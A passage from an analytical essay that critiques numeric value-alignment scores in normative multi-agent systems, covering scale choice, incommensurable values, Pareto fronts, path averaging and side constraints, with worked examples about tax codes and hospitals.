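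Improvements are hard to compare for the same reason. The fairness norms raise fairness by 1.52, about two and a half times the 0.61 by which the equality norms raise equality. But equality started at 0.34 and could have risen by at most 0.66. The fairness norms achieve 96% of the largest possible improvement and the equality norms achieve 92%, so by this measure the two searches were almost equally successful.

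In a weighted sum, doubling a value's weight has the same effect as changing its unit so that its scores double. A programmer therefore can't use the statement "equality is twice as important as fairness" until someone has fixed the units of both.

### Settings that change the score in uHelp

In the mutual-aid app, stakeholders choose how important each property is, and engineers choose its unit. The unit for balanced give and take depends on the largest ratio of requests to offers the formula allows, which Osman and d'Inverno explain "must be selected" for each application. The member with a ratio of 5 in the earlier example scored 0.44 when the maximum was 10, but would score (5 − 1) / (50 − 1) ≈ 0.08 if it were 50.

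The single mothers gave this property an importance of 0.8. When the ratio is 5, raising the maximum from 10 to 50 has the same effect on the score as cutting that importance to about 0.15. An engineer could raise the maximum without asking the mothers, and their diagram would still show 0.8.

The maximum affects only the scores of ratios above 1, so a ratio of 0.8 gets −0.2 whatever the maximum is. The average score of two members with ratios of 5 and 0.8 would be about 0.12 with a maximum of 10 and −0.06 with a maximum of 50. Raising the maximum would therefore change the pair from aligned to misaligned, although neither member had done anything different. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) criticises the standard theory of welfare for failing to distinguish a real change in people's well-being from a change in the scale used to measure it. An operator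 who changes the maximum and then compares this year's score with last year's would make the same mistake.

Properties with an importance of 0 can also affect the score. The published score of 0.475 comes from dividing 0.95 by 2, the number of properties counted. The mothers' taxonomy also contains a third property, which compares requests with the number of times a member was chosen to help, and the mothers gave it an importance of 0. Osman and d'Inverno describe removing such properties from the diagram as an optional step that makes it easier to read. But if the third property stays in, the score falls to 0.95 / 3 ≈ 0.32.

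Dividing by the total of the weights would solve this, because a weight of 0 adds nothing to the total. The score would then be 0.95 / 1.5 ≈ 0.63 in both cases. This change would also make communities easier to compare, because with the published formula and these weights, even a community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75.

The paper also uses two zero points. In the alignment formula, satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, but the formulas that calculate satisfaction give results from −1 to 1. If the 0.5 and 0.9 in the published example came from those formulas, they would correspond to 0.75 and 0.95 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the alignment score would be 0.61. On that scale, a community with no negative importances can never get a negative score, however badly it behaves, although Osman and d'Inverno describe negative scores as misalignment. Changing the scale would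 not reorder communities that share a taxonomy, since it affects all their scores in the same way.

### Adding up people

Economists met the same problem when they tried to combine the welfare of different people. Kenneth Arrow assumed that each person can only rank the alternatives, and that nobody can compare one person's strength of preference with another's. He proved that, with at least three alternatives and a few plausible conditions, the only rule that always turns such rankings into a social ranking makes one person a dictator. Amartya Sen then allowed richer information and studied what it makes possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison:

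- A level comparison tells us whether one person is at least as well off as another.
- A unit comparison tells us how much one person gains from a change relative to what another gains or loses.
- A zero comparison tells us whether a person is above or below a fixed line, such as a poverty line.

Different ways of combining people's welfare require different comparisons between people. The utilitarian sum requires comparable units, while the maximin rule, which ranks societies by their worst-off member, requires comparable levels. The priority view, which gives more weight to benefits for the worse off, requires both, and also a fixed zero when its formula adds up powers of each person's welfare. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, any of these rules can meet Arrow's other conditions once the comparisons it requires are available.

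Sierra and colleagues average preferences over both values and agents, so they need units that are comparable across both. They let each agent rate changes from −1 to 1, but agents may use this range differently. If one agent gives −1 to any inconvenience and another reserves it for disasters, the first has more influence on the average.

A designer could score everyone's best outcome as 1 and everyone's worst as −1. The encyclopedia's objection is that people's best outcomes can differ greatly in cost. Someone happy with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar would both score 1 when they got what they wanted, and treating them as equally well off is not obviously fair.

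Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, apply this theory to concepts with several dimensions by treating each dimension as if it were a person. They note that the dimensions may have different types of scale, a complication that rarely arises with people. In a hospital, waiting time has a ratio scale, but staff may only be able to rank situations by how well patients' dignity is respected. An existing theorem appears to show that no acceptable rule can combine such dimensions. Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem assumes too restrictive a view of measurement, but they do not propose a rule.

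Turning a ranking into numbers is common, but it involves arbitrary choices. Osman and d'Inverno allow this for rankings of how important each property is. Suppose stakeholders say only that balanced give and take matters more than an even division of work. Weights of 1 and 0.5 fit that order, and so do weights of 1 and 0.9. A community that satisfies the two properties to degrees 0.5 and 0.9 scores lower than one with 0.7 and 0.6 under the first pair of weights, but higher under the second.

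### What survives a change of scale

Montes and Sierra can reply that their scale is a declared convention. They give all values the same bounds to make them easier to compare, and say they chose ±1 for convenience. Celsius is also a convention, and weather reports that use it are still informative. Similarly, anyone who knows the grounding can convert a fairness score back into a share of evaders. This is a good defence of reporting a separate score for each value, but it doesn't establish how much of one value is worth a given amount of another.

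Many rankings on a single value stay the same if the designer multiplies every grade by a positive number and adds a constant, because each norm's expected grade changes in the same way. Comparisons of differences also still hold. For example, among the fairness norms, redistribution has a Shapley value of 0.45 and the tax rates have 0.19, so redistribution would still contribute more than twice as much after the change. The signs and ratios of the scores themselves can change.

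If only the order of the grades is meaningful, the test is stricter. Norm A is certain to keep its lead over norm B only if, for every grade, A is at least as likely as B to reach that grade or higher.

The founding formula, from Sierra and colleagues, has the advantage of scoring changes between states, so 0 means that things have become neither better nor worse on average. When the preference is a difference of grades, moving the zero point of the grades doesn't change the sign of the score. Montes and Sierra could get the same advantage by reporting every score relative to the starting society. The equality norms would then score +0.31 for fairness instead of −0.28.

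When there are several values, a norm that scores higher than another on every value will still do so however the designer rescales each value, as long as she uses the same scale for both norms. In the tax simulation, all four sets of norms score higher than the starting state on both equality and fairness. None of the four scores higher than another on both, because each gain in equality comes with a loss in fairness. Without a way to weigh equality against fairness, the scores show only that any of these tax codes is better than none.

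An approximate exchange rate may be enough, if one exists at all. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, finds that even very weak assumptions about how people's well-being compares can narrow the options considerably. The combined norms score 0.71 for equality and 0.88 for fairness, against 0.74 and 0.74 for the norms that maximise the lower score. In a weighted sum, the combined norms score higher unless a point of equality is worth more than about 4.7 points of fairness. People who disagree about the exact rate could still agree on the combined norms, provided none of them thinks lowering the Gini index by 0.1 matters more than moving about five evaders into the poorest fifth.

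## Values that may have no common scale

Some philosophers deny that we can always say, even roughly, how much of one value would make up for a loss of another. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin argued that ends such as liberty and equality conflict, and that no single standard settles every conflict between them. He thought that grading all values on one scale would make moral decision "an operation which a slide-rule could, in principle, perform". An alignment score that covers several values is a calculation of this kind.

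### Incomparability, parity and uncertainty

Two values are incommensurable if they have no common measure. A choice between them can still be easy. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The two goods have little in common, yet nobody would hesitate. Wang therefore applies the term to options, which are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Joseph Raz gave much the same definition in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

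Wang's main example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre during the Second World War. The student could join the Free French and fight the Nazis, or stay home with his elderly mother, who would be miserable without him. He had a good idea of what each choice would lead to, but still found neither better.

Philosophers explain such cases differently. Raz thought the options are incomparable, so reason cannot guide the choice, however much depends on it. Ruth Chang thinks many such options are comparable because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. It may also be that one option is better and the student doesn't know which.

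| Relation between the options | What it means | Does a small improvement to one option settle the choice? | Would knowing more settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | They have exactly the same value | Yes | No |
| Incomparable | No relation of value holds between them | No | No |
| On a par | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | No | No |
| Uncertain | One is better, or they are equal, but the chooser can't tell | Perhaps not, as far as the chooser can tell | Yes |

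Authors define incommensurability in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values distinguishes whether two values share a unit of measurement from whether two options can be compared. A person may be able to compare two options without a unit for measuring the difference between them.

### The small-improvement argument

Raz and others have argued that incommensurable options exist by asking what a slight improvement would do. For Sartre's student, the argument has four premises:

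1. Joining the Free French is neither better nor worse than staying at home.
2. Joining and making a slightly larger contribution to the war is better than joining.
3. Joining and making a slightly larger contribution is still not better than staying at home.
4. If joining and staying were equally good, anything better than joining would also be better than staying.

The second and third premises describe something that is better than joining but not better than staying. Joining and staying therefore can't be equally good, given the fourth premise. Neither is better than the other, given the first. So none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between them.

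Few people would dispute the second premise. The fourth follows from the transitivity of "at least as good as", which most theories of value accept. Critics therefore usually attack the first and third premises, which depend on the student's judgement that neither option is better.

The argument doesn't show whether the options are incomparable or on a par. To argue for parity, Chang imagines a dreadful painter who is clearly less creative than Mozart and who improves a little at a time until he is as good as Michelangelo. If no small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Michelangelo and Mozart are comparable too. Critics answer that similar reasoning would prove that a heap of sand is still a heap after losing its grains one by one. The dispute matters less to a designer of norms than to philosophers, because a single score can't represent either incomparability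 or parity.

### Vagueness, ignorance and revealed choices

John Broome, in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), suggests that "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is. If so, the claim that joining is better than staying would be neither true nor false, and the first premise would not be true.

Broome's argument for this view starts with a long series of versions of staying at home, from dreadful to wonderful. The worst are worse than joining, the best are better, and those in the middle form a zone where neither option seems better. The zone presumably has no sharp edge, so near its lower edge there should be a version that is definitely not better than joining, but not definitely worse. Broome holds that joining must then be better, because there is something to be said for the claim that it is better and nothing for the opposite claim. But that puts this version outside the zone,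 so the edge is sharp after all. Broome concludes that throughout the zone it is vague which option is better. Erik Carlson and others reject the principle Broome uses to infer that joining is better near the edge.

Even if Broome is right, his view doesn't justify using a single score. If "better" is vague between several ways of weighing equality against fairness, one tax code is definitely better than another only if it ranks higher under all of them, but an alignment score uses just one.

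Another reply is that one option is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the student can't work out which. Wang describes this as a minority view and points out that the choice would still feel hard if the student could predict all the consequences. This objection isn't decisive, because the student might still not know how much those consequences matter. If the reply is correct, there is a right exchange rate, and designers can treat it as an unknown quantity to estimate.

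Economists often give a third reply, that people reveal a trade-off whenever they choose. A government that pays for some crash barriers and not for others has put a price on lives, even if nobody meant to. By this reasoning, the student will also reveal a trade-off by joining the army or staying at home.

But a choice can come about in several ways. In Wang's example, someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have had no preference until she thought it over. Raz noted that people accept jobs that take them away from their spouses for a month, but would be indignant if someone offered them the same money just to stay away. For them, refusing to put a price on the relationship is part of being married, so an exchange rate between money and time together, calculated from the job, would misdescribe what they value.

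A stronger version of the economists' reply is based on consistency. Suppose someone finds A and B incommensurable, and A+ is slightly better than A. She might swap A+ for B, since B is no worse, and then swap B for A, which leaves her with something worse than she started with. A complete ranking would prevent this, but so would a rule against accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up, and that rule doesn't require an exchange rate between A and B.

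### A number for every pair of states

The footnote in the founding paper ties consequentialism to commensurable values, which is too strong as a general claim. A consequentialist judges actions by their outcomes, but some outcomes may not be rankable against each other. She can still hold that an action is permissible as long as no alternative has a better outcome. Amartya Sen defended this way of choosing, which doesn't require the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative.

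The footnote is true of the mathematics that Sierra and colleagues use. They assign a number to every pair of states, and since 0 already means indifference, no number is left for "neither better nor equal". In another footnote, they raise the problem of trade-offs by asking what a person's overall preference should be if a change is more strongly preferred in terms of security than in terms of privacy, but the possible answers are all numbers.

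A designer might enter 0 for incommensurable states anyway. The definition allows this because it does not require preferences to be transitive, but the average then becomes unreliable. Suppose A+ is better than A, and both are incommensurable with B. Moving from A+ to B and then to A scores 0, because each step has a preference of 0. Moving directly from A+ to A gets a negative score, although the start and end states are the same. A society could get worse through a series of such detours without changing its alignment score.

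Montes and Sierra avoid this because they give each state one grade per value and combine those grades into a single number. If A and B get the same combined grade, A+, the slightly improved version of A, must rank above B. Their method can therefore never treat the fairness of a tax system as incommensurable with its equality.

The papers on learning values also assume that any two options can be compared. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define a person's value system as a weak order, which ranks or ties every two options. So does *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A Swiss traveller who could not compare a faster route with a cheaper one would still have had to pick one, and the model could treat her choice only as evidence of how she weighs speed against cost or as noise.

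Osman and d'Inverno are more permissive. They allow a partial order of importance, in which some properties have no rank relative to each other, but they suggest converting it into numbers, which makes every pair of properties comparable. If a community declines to rank balanced give and take against an even division of work, assigning a number to each will still make one more important than the other or make them equally important.

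### Four tax codes and five rules

The optimised tax codes show how much their ranking depends on how a designer combines values. The "balanced norms" are those that maximise the lower of the two scores. The table gives the published scores, then how five rules rank the codes.

| | Equality norms | Fairness norms | Combined norms | Balanced norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality score | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
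| Fairness score | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Rank by average | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Rank by lower score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rank by Montes and Sierra's product | 4 | 2 (tie) | 1 | 2 (tie) |
| Rank with equality first | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Rank with fairness first | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each of the four sets of norms ranks first under at least one rule for combining the scores. The average puts the combined norms first at 0.795, the fairness norms second at 0.765 and the balanced norms third at 0.74. Ranking by the lower score instead moves the balanced norms to first. That rule assumes that a society is only as well aligned overall as it is with the value it neglects most, whereas averaging assumes that success on one value makes up for failure on another. These are moral assumptions, and running the simulation can't show which is right.

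The average is also only one of many weighted sums. If w is the weight on equality, between 0 and 1, the score becomes

w × (equality score) + (1 − w) × (fairness score)

This gives 0.93 − 0.33w for the fairness norms and 0.88 − 0.17w for the combined norms. The two are equal when w is 0.05 / 0.16, or about 0.31. The other boundaries can be calculated the same way.

| Weight on equality | Code with the highest score |
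|---|---|
| 0 to 0.31 | Fairness norms |
| 0.31 to 0.824 | Combined norms |
| 0.824 to 0.829 | Balanced norms |
| 0.829 to 1 | Equality norms |

Each code ranks first at some weight from 0 to 1. The balanced norms lead only in a tiny interval, and always by less than 0.001, so rounding in the published figures could account for their lead. The combined norms lead over about half of the range. This counts in their favour but doesn't prove they are best, because nothing so far shows that the weights in that half are the reasonable ones.

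### What could make a weight correct?

Suppose the designer sets the weight on equality at 0.5 and a critic says it should be 0.9. One of them can be mistaken only if some fact determines the correct weight.

There would be a right way to weigh equality against fairness if both mattered only as means to something else. If they mattered only because they improve people's lives, for example, the right weight would depend on how much each improves them, which economists could in principle measure. But many people want tax evaders punished even when nobody else gains from it, and their concern for fairness isn't only a concern for welfare.

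The designer could instead ask people how many evaders they would want in the poorest fifth in exchange for a given rise in inequality. Their answers would be evidence about what they think, and a narrow spread would be reassuring. However, someone who finds two tax codes incommensurable has no such number in mind. If the questionnaire requires one, she will make one up, and the average will include it.

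A legislature could also set the weight. This seems the most defensible source for a public system, since elected representatives routinely settle conflicts between values and can be voted out. But a vote makes a weight binding without making it correct, and the legislature could have chosen 0.6 without error. A designer who uses its weight should therefore describe the result as alignment with the legislature's decision about equality and fairness, which doesn't require the two values to have a common measure.

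### Rankings and thresholds

Several methods avoid estimating a weight. In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) drop the numerical support rates of their earlier program. The regulator says which norms promote which values and ranks the values by importance. Higher values take strict priority, so lower values matter only when sets of norms tie on the higher ones.

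In this version of the airport example, an open border competes with six norms that promote safety by requiring travellers to show documents, pass a security check or fill in a customs form. The open border excludes all six. Some of the six also overlap, so at most three can apply together. The 2018 method gives the open border a utility of 2 and each safety norm a utility of 1, so it selects three safety norms even if the society ranks free movement above safety. Given that ranking, the 2020 method selects the open border.

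To find the answer efficiently, Serramia and colleagues convert the ranking back into numbers. The norm for free crossing gets 7 points and each safety norm gets 1, so the six safety norms together can't outweigh it. They prove that maximising these points gives the same result as following the ranking. They don't need to estimate how much safety is worth a little free movement, because the ranking assumes that no amount is.

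The method of Serramia and colleagues also leaves no room for incommensurable values. It requires a total ranking because, they note, a partial order doesn't allow every pair of elements to be compared. A regulator who can't rank free movement against safety could at most declare a tie. Every norm would then count the same, and the three safety norms would outweigh the one norm for free movement. Serramia and colleagues criticise the 2018 method for favouring values that many norms support, but their own method does this whenever two values tie. If an official had written the right to cross as four separate, compatible norms, the open border would have won.

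For the tax codes, strict priority gives extreme results. Putting equality first selects the equality norms, whatever their effect on evaders. Putting fairness first selects the fairness norms because their fairness score is slightly higher (0.93 against 0.88), and ignores the loss of 0.11 in equality. Scores measured to several decimal places almost never tie exactly, so the second value would hardly ever affect the decision.

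A designer who cares about both values could set a minimum for each and accept any norms that meet both minimums. Montes and Sierra's degree of compatibility works this way, with the same minimum for all values. At a minimum of 0.6, the fairness, combined and balanced norms all pass. At 0.7 the fairness norms fail, at 0.72 only the balanced norms pass, and at 0.75 none do.

Thresholds make sense where there is an independent reason for them, such as a legal limit on pollution or a poverty line. They don't require the designer to say how much of one value makes up for a loss of another. But she still has to choose when several codes meet every threshold, and when none does, she has to decide which threshold to relax. If she raises a shared threshold until only one code is left, she is maximising the lower of the two scores, which is again a single number. Some clear improvements also don't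 raise the lower score. A code that scored 0.74 for equality and 0.90 for fairness would only tie with the balanced norms, although it would be no worse for equality and much better for fairness.

### Pareto fronts and sets of weights

A set of norms is on the Pareto front if no alternative does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. A designer who chooses from the front knows that no alternative would improve one value without worsening another, and doesn't have to weight the values. In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) applied several multi-objective evolutionary algorithms, which are often used to find such fronts, to toy tax scenarios with two and five values. They stress the importance of understanding how values are related when prioritising them, so somebody still has to set priorities.

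Finding the front may eliminate few options or none. None of the four tax codes beats another on both values, so all four are on the front. The problem grows with the number of values. If 1,000 codes had random, independent scores on each value, the front would contain about 7 of them on average with two values and about 157 with five. A code that is slightly better than all the others on one value and terrible on the other four would also be on the front.

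Wang describes a use of this method in liver transplants. Sharing organs over longer distances gives patients in different regions more equal access, but it increases transport times and the risk of damage to the organ. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies with US registry data and plotted the trade-offs. They could rule out policies that did worse than another in every respect, and they left the choice among the rest to the policy community.

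Wang's own proposal would narrow the choice further. It builds on Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz's view that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. An AI system could contain many reward models, each with a different permissible set of weights. The system would prefer an option only if all the models agreed, and if they disagreed, it would classify the choice as hard.

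Suppose that any weight on equality from 0.2 to 0.5 is permissible. The combined norms and the fairness norms rank above the other two codes under every such weight. But the fairness norms rank first below 0.31 and the combined norms rank first above it, so neither is better. Raising the equality score of the fairness norms from 0.60 to 0.62 would improve them under every permissible weight, but it would move the boundary only to about 0.36. The ranking of the two codes would still depend on the weight, so they fit the small-improvement argument's description of incommensurable options.

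Uncertainty about the weight would give a different result. If one weight between 0.2 and 0.5 were correct and the designer thought every weight in that range equally likely, the expected score would be the score at the average weight, 0.35. The combined norms would score 0.8205 and the fairness norms 0.8145, but the small improvement would raise the fairness norms to 0.8215, putting them ahead. A designer who mistakes incommensurability for uncertainty will therefore treat a 0.001 difference in expected score as a reason to change the tax code.

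Wang's method contains most of the others as special cases. With a single permissible weight it gives a complete ranking, and with every weight from 0 to 1 it leaves these four tax codes unranked, just as the Pareto front does. Its weakness is that someone must decide which weights are permissible. The endpoints of a range from 0.2 to 0.5 are as precise as a single weight, and excluding 0.19 is no easier to justify. Wang presents the method as a conceptual exploration and does not test whether it would work in practice.

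### Whether an optimiser can recognise a hard choice

Wang claims more broadly that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot identify incommensurable options. An agent that maximises one reward function gives every option a number, so when it compares two options, it finds either that one is better or that they are equal. An agent that looks for the Pareto front can list the undominated options, but the list doesn't distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones, or even from pairs in which one option is obviously better, such as preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

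This claim is clearly right about an agent with one fixed reward function, and about an alignment score that combines several values. It is less convincing as a limit on optimisers in general, because each model in Wang's proposal is an ordinary optimiser, and the system identifies hard choices by comparing the models' answers. The obstacle comes from using only one function, which a designer can change, and Wang accepts that the problem may be solvable.

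Repeated choices may provide evidence of incommensurability, contrary to the claim that people's choices cannot reveal it. A single record that someone went to Lisbon does not show whether she preferred it. But if she chose Lisbon over another city about half the time, and still did so after a small discount on the Lisbon trip, it would be unlikely that she valued the two cities exactly equally.

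This test is very demanding in practice. Someone who valued the cities equally but chose somewhat randomly might respond to the discount by choosing Lisbon 51% of the time. A conventional statistical test needs roughly 20,000 choices to distinguish 51% from 50%. Researchers could pool the choices of many people, but a population in which half strongly prefer Lisbon and half strongly prefer Barcelona would also split evenly and ignore the discount. Researchers would also struggle to separate incommensurability from uncertainty using choices alone, although having people spend a week in each city should reduce the uncertainty. Wang's claim therefore holds for the data researchers usually have, such as the nine choices per traveller in the Swiss study, even if it is too strong in principle.

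Researchers could also ask people directly. Wang concedes that this could work in theory, but doubts that ordinary respondents can tell incommensurability from indifference, and worries that relying on experts would be undemocratic. This seems too pessimistic, because respondents don't need the concept if the survey asks a plain question, such as "Would a €10 discount settle it for you?" Researchers could learn from the answers where a single weight misrepresents people, though not whether Broome is right about vagueness.

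Wang adds that people can resolve hard choices by deliberating until they prefer one option, and in doing so may change what they care about. Wang knows of no AI system that can change its objectives with that kind of autonomy, and doubts that building one would be wise.

Unlike a self-driving car, which has to choose between trajectories at every moment, a society adopts a tax code rarely and has time to argue about it. The program can therefore leave the hard choices to people and show what each choice depends on, such as the range of weights for which the combined norms win. Legislators could debate whether that range covers every view they consider reasonable, which is easier than agreeing on a weight.

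## What an average over outcomes leaves out

A weight sets how much equality counts relative to fairness in a single state. But a set of norms can lead to many states along many paths, and the score reduces them all to one number. Sierra and colleagues calculate the average change, while Montes and Sierra calculate the average final grade. Both averages discard information, even if the designer cares about only one value and has defined it well.

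### How the middle of a path drops out

When the preference between two states is a difference of grades, g(s′) − g(s), the grades in the middle of a path cancel, as mentioned earlier. For a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the sum is

[g(s₁) − g(s₀)] + [g(s₂) − g(s₁)] + … + [g(sₙ) − g(sₙ₋₁)] = g(sₙ) − g(s₀)

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Nothing that happens between the two ends of the path affects its score.

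The equal-totals definition of equality has this form, with g equal to minus the inequality. For example, two players who both start at 10 in the prisoner's dilemma without tax might play ten rounds in which the second player exploits the first for five rounds, and then the first exploits the second for five. Or they might alternate every round, taking turns exploiting each other.

| | Five rounds each | Taking turns |
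|---|---|---|
| Final totals | (55, 55) | (55, 55) |
| Score for equality | 0 | 0 |
| Highest inequality along the way | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Average inequality over the ten rounds | 0.51 | 0.14 |

Halfway through the first game, one player has 10 and the other has 55. Few people who value equality would call the two games equally good, but each formula gives them equal scores.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, this cancellation is useful. Trainers often add small bonuses for progress, but a badly chosen bonus can distract the learner. In a well-known case, a simulated cyclist rode in circles to keep collecting its bonus. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that bonuses don't change which policy is best if they are differences in a "potential", a grade for each state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic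 Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, from a given starting state, such bonuses add the same constant to every policy's return, so no policy gains by looping. The learner still has its main reward, which can depend on everything it does along the way. An alignment score has no other reward, so it depends only on where the path starts and ends.

Sierra and colleagues suggest two refinements for future work, and both can give bad results here. One is to give more weight to the distant future. Suppose the second of two steps counts double. A society that falls from a grade of 0 to −0.5 and then recovers to 0 gets a weighted sum of −0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, while one that rises to 0.5 and falls back gets −0.5, so a good period in the middle counts against the norms. The other refinement is to prefer steady change to fluctuation. But taking turns makes inequality rise and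 fall every round, and the variance of its steps is more than twice that of the game with five rounds each, so a penalty for variance would favour the longer exploitation.

A better reply is that the state can include some of the game's history. If it also recorded how many rounds each player had spent far behind, the two games would end in different states. But the designer would have to know in advance which parts of the history matter.

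### When the route matters for no good reason

The founding paper's fourth definition of equality, own gain, has the opposite fault. It divides each gain by the player's new total, so the same overall gain produces a higher sum when it is split into more steps. A player who goes from 10 to 30 in one step gets 20/30, or about 0.67. Stopping at 20 on the way gives 10/20 + 10/30, or about 0.83, and twenty steps of 1 give about 1.07.

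The formula then divides by the number of steps, so a fair comparison needs paths of equal length. Going from 10 to 30 and staying there for a second step averages 0.33, while two gains of 10 average 0.42. The order of the gains also matters. In the game without tax, a player who starts with 10, always defects, and gains 9 and 3 ends with 22 in either order, but the sum is 0.61 if the 9 comes first and 0.64 if the 3 does.

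Totals never fall in this game, but if they could, norms could score well by repeatedly raising and lowering them. Suppose everyone starts with 10, and the norms let them earn 10 twice and then take 20 away. Each cycle would add 0.50 + 0.33 − 0.67, or about 0.17, to the score, although nobody would end it richer. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) explains that a difference of potentials prevents this when later rewards count as much as earlier ones, because the increases around any closed loop equal the decreases.

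This fault is easy to repair by defining the preference as the difference between the logarithms of the two totals. Going from 10 to 30 would then count as 1.10 by any route, so the intermediate totals would again have no effect. The designer could scale the result to fit the range.

### Change and level

Because the founding formula adds up changes, a society scores 0 whether it stays perfect or stays dreadful. In the self-driving car example from Barez and Torr, a car that drives slowly and stays safe scores 0 for safety. Another car might start in an accident and recover, first to the unsafe state and then to the safe one. If recovery reverses the published losses of 0.4 and 0.2, this path scores 0.3, the average of the two gains. By this measure, a norm that requires wrecked cars to be towed away could be better aligned with safety than a norm under which nobody crashes.

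When a preference is a difference between grades, the formula still ranks norms correctly by final state if they all start from the same state and run for the same number of steps. In that case it subtracts the same starting grade from each final grade and divides by the same number. Barez and Torr compare their two norms from the same safe starting point, so their ranking is unaffected.

Comparisons between systems are less reliable because the score measures change. If one hospital's grade for patient safety rises from −0.8 to −0.4 in a year while another's stays at 0.9, the first gets the higher score. That is reasonable for a regulator who wants to know whether new rules helped, but a patient choosing a hospital needs to know the current grade. The second hospital has almost no room to improve, and if its grade slipped to 0.89, its score would be negative, which Sierra and colleagues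 call misalignment.

### One path in a thousand

Barez and Torr keep the founding paper's simplification that all paths are equally likely, although they list transition probabilities in their example. A safe car that drives slowly stays safe with probability 0.9. They don't specify which state it enters the other tenth of the time, and the score of 0 rests on the assumption that it stays safe.

Giving every path equal weight can exaggerate a danger. If a car has four possible paths and one of them is a crash that happens once in a million drives, the crash still gets a quarter of the weight. Weighting paths by their number of steps can hide a danger, because paths that end in disaster tend to be short. Suppose one drive ends in a crash after two steps, with changes of −0.2 and −0.4, and another continues safely for 98 steps with no net change. Sierra and colleagues pool all 100 steps and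 get −0.006. Barez and Torr average within each drive first and get −0.15.

Montes and Sierra's expected value weights each path by its probability, which avoids both problems. But even with the right probabilities, a rare catastrophe may hardly change the average. Suppose norm A leads to a grade of 0.8 on 999 of 1,000 equally likely paths and to a collapse, graded −1, on the other. Norm B always leads to 0.79. A's average is about 0.798, so A ranks above B despite the risk of collapse.

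Score of A = 0.999 × 0.8 + 0.001 × (−1) = 0.7982

Norm A still has the higher average. The collapse lowers it by only 0.0018, and no grade could make the drop much larger. Grades run from −1 to 1, so a path with probability p can reduce the average by at most 2p.

The floor of −1 also limits how low any state can be graded. If the death of one patient gets −1, so does the death of a thousand. The designer could keep −1 for the very worst state, but the grades of ordinary states would then be too close together for most designers to interpret. Suppose the collapse is 10,000 times as bad as the difference between an ordinary state graded 0 and one graded 1. On an unbounded scale, a one in a thousand chance of collapse would lower norm A's average by about 10, leaving it far below norm B's. Rescaling those grades to the range from −1 to 1 preserves the ranking, but ordinary grades of 0.8 and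 0.79 end up about 0.000002 apart.

A simulation may also miss the collapse. If an event has a one in a thousand chance of occurring on each path, there is about a 61% chance that it appears in none of the 500 paths that Montes and Sierra sample. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 paths. Searching for the best norms makes this worse, because the search tends to select norms whose disasters happened not to appear in the sample.

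Defenders of expected value can answer that the average is the right summary as long as the grades reflect how bad each outcome is. I find this convincing as a reply about averages, but it depends entirely on the grades being accurate. It also allows for caution, such as preferring a reliable reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. This example comes from Skalse and Abate (2024), *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Montes and Sierra's designer can express that preference by applying a curve, such as the square root, to the final total. Skalse and Abate prove that rewards given step by step generally can't reproduce such a curve for every possible path. Storing running totals in the state, as in the prisoner's dilemma, avoids the problem.

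### Acts that are wrong whatever they lead to

The formulas of Sierra and colleagues and of Montes and Sierra depend only on states, following the consequentialist view both papers adopt. Many people believe that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best available outcome. Suppose two doctors each want their patient to accept an operation that will help her. One explains the risks and the other lies about them. Both patients agree and recover. If the state records only the patients' health, both doctors get the same score.

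The designer could record lies in the state and give a lower grade to states in which someone has lied. This would penalize the dishonest doctor, but it treats a lie as a bad outcome to be weighed against others. If one lie would prevent two colleagues from lying, telling it earns the higher score. Robert Nozick called such a view a "utilitarianism of rights". He contrasted it with side constraints, which limit what a person may do even when breaking them would prevent more violations by others.

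Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy can include a rule against lying, but their formula averages this property with the others. Suppose a hospital's taxonomy has ten properties, each with an importance of 1, and one of them is that staff don't lie to patients. An honest hospital satisfies that property fully and the other nine to degree 0.7, so it scores (1 + 9 × 0.7) / 10 = 0.73. A hospital that always lies but satisfies the other nine to degree 0.85 scores higher, at 0.765.

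Importance can't go above 1, but the designer can reduce the importance of the other nine properties to 0.1. Together they then add at most 0.9 to the sum, which can't make up for a complete failure to be honest. The honest hospital now scores 0.163 and the lying one about 0.077. But satisfaction comes in degrees, so a hospital that lies in 5% of consultations might satisfy the honesty property to degree 0.95. It would then score 0.172, which is higher than the honest hospital's score. To prevent this, the designer could count the property as satisfied only if nobody ever lies, but then lies after the first would not lower the score any further.

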